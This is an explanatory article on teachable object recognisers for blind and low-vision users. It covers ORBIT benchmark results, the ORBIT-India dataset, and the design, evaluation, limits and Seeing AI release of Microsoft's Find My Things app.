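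The 2022 winner was by Gu, Chi and colleagues, who described it in *Improving ProtoNet for Few-Shot Video Object Recognition* (2022). Their largest gain, 2.9 points, came from adjusting the averages for a user's objects relative to one another so that they were easier to tell apart. Taking clips evenly from across each teaching video added 1.5 points, and training on altered copies of the clips added 0.9. Discarding clips that seemed to show no object added only 0.1. Empty frames may do little harm, but the detector only looked for edges, so it could presumably have mistaken a patterned tablecloth for an object.

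These scores are old as of December 2026, and the best of them came from an image model with only about four million parameters. Karamolegkou and colleagues have since used ORBIT to test much larger general models, but on different tasks, so their scores are not comparable with these.

### ORBIT-India

Most of the original collectors lived in Britain, Canada, the United States or Australia, and all needed a fairly recent iPhone or iPad. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) applies the method in India, which has the world's largest blind population. Between July and December 2023, 12 blind or low-vision people there recorded 587 videos of 76 objects, which the researchers split into 105,243 images.

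Over 90% of India's smartphone users have Android phones, so the researchers adapted an iPhone app for Android. They also added instructions in Hindi, but only one collector used the Hindi version. Many Android phones had poorer cameras, and the app could not turn on the flash automatically in dim light as it could on an iPhone, so the team added a warning about poor lighting. The app also gave sound and vibration cues to help people keep the object in view.

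The videos show steel drinking glasses, bangles and hair oil, and toothbrushes that some families keep near the kitchen sink. One man filmed his belan, an Indian rolling pin, because he expected an app to label it a stick. The researchers mostly kept people's own names for their objects, including "trofi" for a trophy.

Filming took three and a half hours per person on average, and half of the collectors reported that their phones overheated or ran out of battery. In return, they could choose 500 rupees (about £5) or six months' use of the app's finding feature. The first British collectors had received £50 for a similar task. Prices are lower in India, but £5 is still very little for half a day's work. Three people had access to the finding feature, and neither of the two the researchers interviewed had used it.

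Protecting privacy took much longer than filming. Gesu India, the first author, spent 300 hours inspecting and labelling the images, or about half an hour per video. Checking 100 videos for the original ORBIT had taken about an hour, without detailed labelling. She and her colleagues masked private details, such as faces in family photographs and names on certificates, in 68 videos.

One collector knowingly filmed two trophies he was proud of, which showed his full name and his employer's address. The researchers masked these details anyway, which was sensible for a public dataset but overrode the choice of someone who understood what he was sharing. The disability-first approach to data collection does not settle who should decide in such a case.

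The dataset covers only a small part of Indian life. Eleven of the 12 collectors came from the country's largest and most developed cities, nine were men, and none was older than 37. Seven people supplied 70 of the 76 objects.

India and colleagues did not test any model on the data, so they have not shown that it improves recognition. The data may matter less for a teachable recogniser than for an ordinary one, since a user in Delhi can teach the phone to recognise her own belan even if the model wasn't trained on any. But the model still needs embeddings that distinguish a belan from a stick, and training on Indian videos might improve them. The researchers suggest testing how well models trained on the original ORBIT adapt to the Indian videos. Training a second model on both datasets and comparing the two on videos from new Indian users would show whether the extra data helps.

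## Find My Things: teaching a phone to find an object

ORBIT tests whether a model can name the object in a picture, but someone who has lost her keys needs to know where they are. Find My Things, which runs on the iPhone, uses sound and vibration to lead users to objects they have taught it to recognize. Morrison, Grayson and colleagues (2023) explain it in *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* using the example of Dayla, an invented user whose lip balm keeps rolling away.

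### Teaching the phone

1. Dayla puts the lip balm on a table, touches it with her phone and taps the screen. ARKit, Apple's augmented-reality software, places an invisible anchor at that point in the room.
2. She slowly draws the phone back towards her shoulder. The app saves a frame every two millimetres until it has 200, so the movement covers about 40 centimetres.
3. If the anchor leaves the picture, the phone vibrates and a voice tells her which way to move.
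4. She films another side of the lip balm, then makes two more videos with it on a chair and on the floor.
5. The app keeps 20 frames from each video, turns all 80 into embeddings and averages them.

The last step happens on the phone and takes about three seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro, or eight on an iPhone 8. The anchor serves the same purpose as the free hand of ORBIT's collectors. But it marks a fixed place, so if Dayla knocks the lip balm aside, the phone will presumably keep directing her to the original spot.

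### Finding the object

The next morning, Dayla selects "lip balm" and sweeps the phone around the kitchen. The recogniser is a prototypical network, which measures how closely a picture matches the lip balm's average but can't locate the lip balm in it. The app therefore cuts each camera frame into crops of different sizes, compares each one with the average, and divides the most promising crops further. This should also help with clutter, because a small crop around the lip balm leaves out the teapot beside it.

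Any crop that passes a medium confidence threshold counts as a likely location. The app averages the centres of these crops, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. If one crop has a confidence of 0.6 and a centre 100 pixels from the left, and another has a confidence of 0.9 and a centre at 150 pixels, the estimate is (0.6 × 100 + 0.9 × 150) ÷ 1.5 = 130 pixels. The app starts guiding Dayla only if the estimated point falls inside a crop that passes a second, higher threshold.

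The app then has to turn a point on the screen into a place in the room. On iPhones with LiDAR, it uses this laser scanner to measure distance. On others, it relies on ARKit's estimate of where the surfaces are. Each frame takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to process. The range is about four metres, so Dayla may have to try several rooms.

As Dayla approaches the lip balm, the beeps get faster and higher and the vibration gets stronger. With early versions, people often stepped past the object and felt around on the floor while it lay behind them. On a Microsoft Research podcast in 2024, Grayson said the team fixed this by changing the sounds within the last yard and telling users to move the phone down. The phone then works like a metal detector, and a final sound means the object is within reach. If Dayla suspects that the app is leading her to the wrong place, she can press a button to clear its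 guesses and start again.

### What makes a good example

Sharp, well-framed pictures were the worst for teaching the phone. Morrison and colleagues took 158 objects from ORBIT's test set and varied the share of teaching frames that were both blurred and badly framed.

| Flawed teaching frames | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 96.0% |
| 40% | 96.5% |
| 60% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 97.0% |
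| 100% | 96.8% |

Most of the gain came from the first 20%, and even teaching with only flawed frames worked better than teaching with perfect ones. The researchers think this is because the pictures people take while searching are flawed too. The only harmful flaw was the object leaving the frame, so the app warns about that and ignores blur.

Accuracy peaked at 10 to 20 frames per video, and going above 20 lowered it by three to four points. With more frames, the averages for different objects moved closer together while the embeddings for each object spread out. The researchers suspected that the extra flawed frames added noise, though this seems somewhat at odds with flawed frames being better for training. They limited users to four videos per object because several people had tried to improve poor recognition by adding more.

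### Choosing a model for a phone

The team ran about 790 experiments on ORBIT to find ten candidate models. The table compares three of the image models the team considered, with times measured on a graphics card.

| Image model | Parameters | ProtoNets accuracy | Fine-tuning accuracy | ProtoNets time | Fine-tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 4 million | 69.8% | 68.8% | 2 s | 36 s |
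| EfficientNetV2 | 20 million | 73.8% | 71.6% | 3 s | 62 s |
| CLIP (ViT-B-32) | 87 million | 74.8% | 73.8% | 2 s | 55 s |

CLIP was five points more accurate than EfficientNetB0 and just as quick to personalise on a graphics card, but it was far slower on a phone. On the podcast, Massiceti recalled that some of the largest models drained the battery in a couple of minutes. The team settled on EfficientNetB0. In the last round of testing, team members held up two phones running different models and searched for the same object with both. They chose the model that worked better in use, because even small delays made searching frustrating and they doubted that the remaining differences in scores mattered much to users.

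The 69.8% here and the 97.0% for flawed examples come from different tests on ORBIT videos, so the second is not an improvement on the first. Neither figure measures how often the app finds a lost object.

### The citizen designers

Much of the design came from work with eight blind or low-vision people aged 14 to 25, recruited through VICTA, a British charity. The researchers called them citizen designers and hoped that some would go on to work in technology. Three read Braille and used screen readers, and the other five read print and used magnification. They attended three one-day workshops over four months. In the mornings, they learned about design and computer vision, using a tactile model of a phone screen to understand ideas such as perspective. In the afternoons, they tried prototypes.

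The researchers at first let users choose their own backgrounds for the videos. The designers found this tiring, so the app now suggests a table, a chair and the floor, which may all be within reach of a seated user. Filming an object freely from all sides also took the designers more thought and time than moving the phone away from it, and it did not improve recognition. The designers found constant directions stressful and preferred to hear only when something had gone wrong. One asked for vibration to avoid attracting attention in public.

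They also showed how easily a sensible person can misunderstand the model. One designer filmed her headphones from far away, hoping the app would then recognise them at that distance. This followed the idea that examples should resemble real use, but it doesn't work with this model. Another designer worked out that the app was bad at recognising a plain object, such as a ball, if it had learned the object against a background of the same colour.

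The designers could make such discoveries because they tried the app right after teaching it. They had just put the object down, so they knew where it was and could check whether the app found it on a tartan carpet or from across the room. They much preferred this to feedback about how individual examples affected the model. Users therefore teach the app one object at a time, and it then goes directly to the search screen.

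Morrison and colleagues recommend the same approach for other teachable systems. They say developers should experiment to find which examples work before designing the interface, give users a clear structure without directing every movement, and make it quick to test the result and teach again. Earlier guidelines for teachable software encouraged users to experiment, but this approach leaves most of the experimenting to developers.

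It saves users effort but gives them few ways to improve a poor result. Dayla cannot add a fifth video or replace a bad one, so she has to film all four again. The researchers did not report how often people in their later study refilmed their videos, or whether it helped. Reteaching, the last step of the teaching loop, is therefore largely untested.

### Other ways to guide the camera

Two earlier apps gave users more feedback. One of them, *ReCog* (Ahmetovic, Sato and colleagues, 2020), used speech and sound to tell people how to frame an object while they photographed it. Ten blind people tried the app with and without this guidance. The guidance helped novices in particular become more confident and accurate and learn to take better photos. Other users may therefore not share the citizen designers' dislike of constant guidance, since all eight designers were young people who used their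 phones confidently.

In *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022), Hong, Gandhi and colleagues instead had their app, MyCam, describe the photos. Users took 30 photos of each object. After each photo, MyCam reported whether the image was blurred, the object was partly cut off or too small, or a hand was visible. At the end, it gave percentages for how much the object's size, the viewpoint and the background varied.

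Twelve blind people trained MyCam to recognise three very similar bags of snacks. The share of photos that cut off part of the object fell from 56% for the first photo to 37% for the last. The app's descriptions were often wrong, and one man stopped trusting it when it reported a hand that he knew was not there. The recognisers' average accuracy on people's own test photos was 65%. Seven of the 12 people found taking 30 photos tedious. The woman with the most accurate recogniser was only neutral about it, "because it took so much work to get that small amount of performance".

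Taking the photos took an average of 143.8 seconds per object, or 2.4 minutes, which is also the average time people later needed to teach an object to Find My Things. If filming is less of a chore than taking photos, that is probably because it takes less thought, at least until practice also makes it faster.

The results on flawed examples also raise the possibility that MyCam led people to take tidier photos than a recogniser needs. But MyCam used a different model, and Morrison and colleagues warn that a good example for one system may not be good for another. Blind users could also learn something about what was in their training pictures from MyCam's descriptions, whereas with Find My Things they mostly have to trust that their videos are good enough.

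### The user study

The team tested Find My Things over three weeks. After a half-hour briefing, participants spent an hour on their own, wherever they chose, teaching the app to recognize three objects and finding each one twice. They then taught it two more objects and used it freely for a week.

Most participants came from a back-to-work programme at the Canadian National Institute for the Blind, and three were citizen designers. The researchers report 15 participants but describe the designers as "an additional three", which could make the total 18. Fifteen is more likely, because every survey result is out of 15 and one respondent mentions being deaf, as one of the designers was.

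Participants used the app 116 times. The researchers excluded 30 of these uses because of technical errors, such as the augmented-reality software failing to start properly or something covering the camera for a long time. In 71 of the remaining 86, participants reported that they had found the object and that the app had helped at least somewhat. This gives the published success rate of 83%. Counting the excluded uses as failures lowers the rate to 61%, which is closer to what users experienced, since the app can't help someone find an object if it doesn't start.

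Both figures rely on the judgement of the participants, who did the tasks without a researcher present and so presumably often knew roughly where the object was. The study also had no comparison condition. Blind people already find things by keeping them in fixed places and searching by touch, and timing the same searches with and without the app would have shown whether it was faster. Three participants had helped to design the app, and about a third of the Canadians regularly tested technology for the institute.

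The researchers also checked recordings of the searches. When an object was in view and within four metres, the app located it correctly 72.4% of the time. This figure does not rely on opinions of the app, but it excludes the time people spent pointing the phone in the wrong direction.

There is stronger evidence that teaching the app is easy. All 15 respondents agreed that they had learned to do it quickly, and the time per object fell to about a minute after three or four objects. Even at 2.4 minutes each, ten objects would take 24 minutes. People taught the app 58 objects, including seven sets of keys, two guide dogs, a pair of pliers and a Braille stylus. Twelve of the 15 felt more confident about finding their things, and nine thought the app would help them search discreetly in public. One participant with memory problems valued it for finding things they had misplaced.

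Some participants wanted to find things they had never expected to lose and so had not taught the app. *NaviSense* (2025) describes an app that avoids this problem by letting users search for an object by name, but the app still has difficulty with objects that look alike.

### Where it fails

Find My Things also confused similar objects. From a distance, it mistook a piece of white fluff for a white laptop charger, though such errors often disappeared as the user got closer. It worked less well in poor light or glare, and when an object was the same colour as the surface beneath it, such as a white earbud on a white tile. In 13 of the valid runs, phones without LiDAR failed to guide the user to the correct location.

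In early testing, the model gave wrong answers with very high confidence when the researchers asked it to tell similar things apart, such as a red marker and a green one. They therefore encourage people to teach it objects that look different, such as keys and a wallet. The problem is the most damaging weakness in the team's argument, because the case for teaching rests largely on such distinctions. On the podcast, Massiceti gave the example of telling your own sunglasses from your partner's, which this model may not be able to do if the two pairs look much alike.

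Newer models may do better. The search robot in *RoboFind* keeps up to eight views of the object and compares each candidate with the closest view rather than an average of them. Some test scenes contained another object of the same kind. In 20 searches, the robot found the right object 17 times, chose the wrong one once and failed to finish twice. Without the check against the stored views, it would have stopped at the wrong object 15 times. On six objects, it succeeded in 10 of 12 searches, compared with 5 of 12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone, although Astra's first stop counted as its final answer. The researchers have not yet tested the robot with blind users.

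### Release in Seeing AI

Microsoft added Find My Things to its free Seeing AI app in 2024. Microsoft's App Store listing, *Seeing AI*, placed the feature in the World channel, which announces nearby objects. In *Find My Things*, an October 2024 Microsoft article, Morrison called the feature one of the first working systems that let the public teach AI to meet their own needs.

Microsoft later redesigned the app. In September 2025, a user replying to *Seeing AI* (Sincar, 2025), a thread on a forum for blind Apple users, listed Find My Things as a separate channel on a phone without LiDAR. By then, Microsoft had removed the app's indoor navigation because a technology it relied on was no longer available. Find My Things was still in the feature list on ClickYourApp's *Seeing AI* page, which includes reviews up to May 2026. The feature seems to be limited to Apple devices, since the Android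 feature list in APKMirror's *What's new in Seeing AI 1.4* (2025) omits it.

Microsoft does not appear to have published figures on how many people use the feature. A listener demonstrated it in 2024 on *Seeing AI Helps You Find Your Objects*, an episode of the podcast Double Tap, but that shows only that one person liked it. None of the recent reviews on ClickYourApp's page mentions it. In April 2026, one Android user asked for Seeing AI to recognise pets, for fear of hurting a small black cat that was hard to see against dark furniture. People in the 2023 study had taught Find My Things to find their guide dogs, but it tended to miss things like a black cat on a dark sofa.
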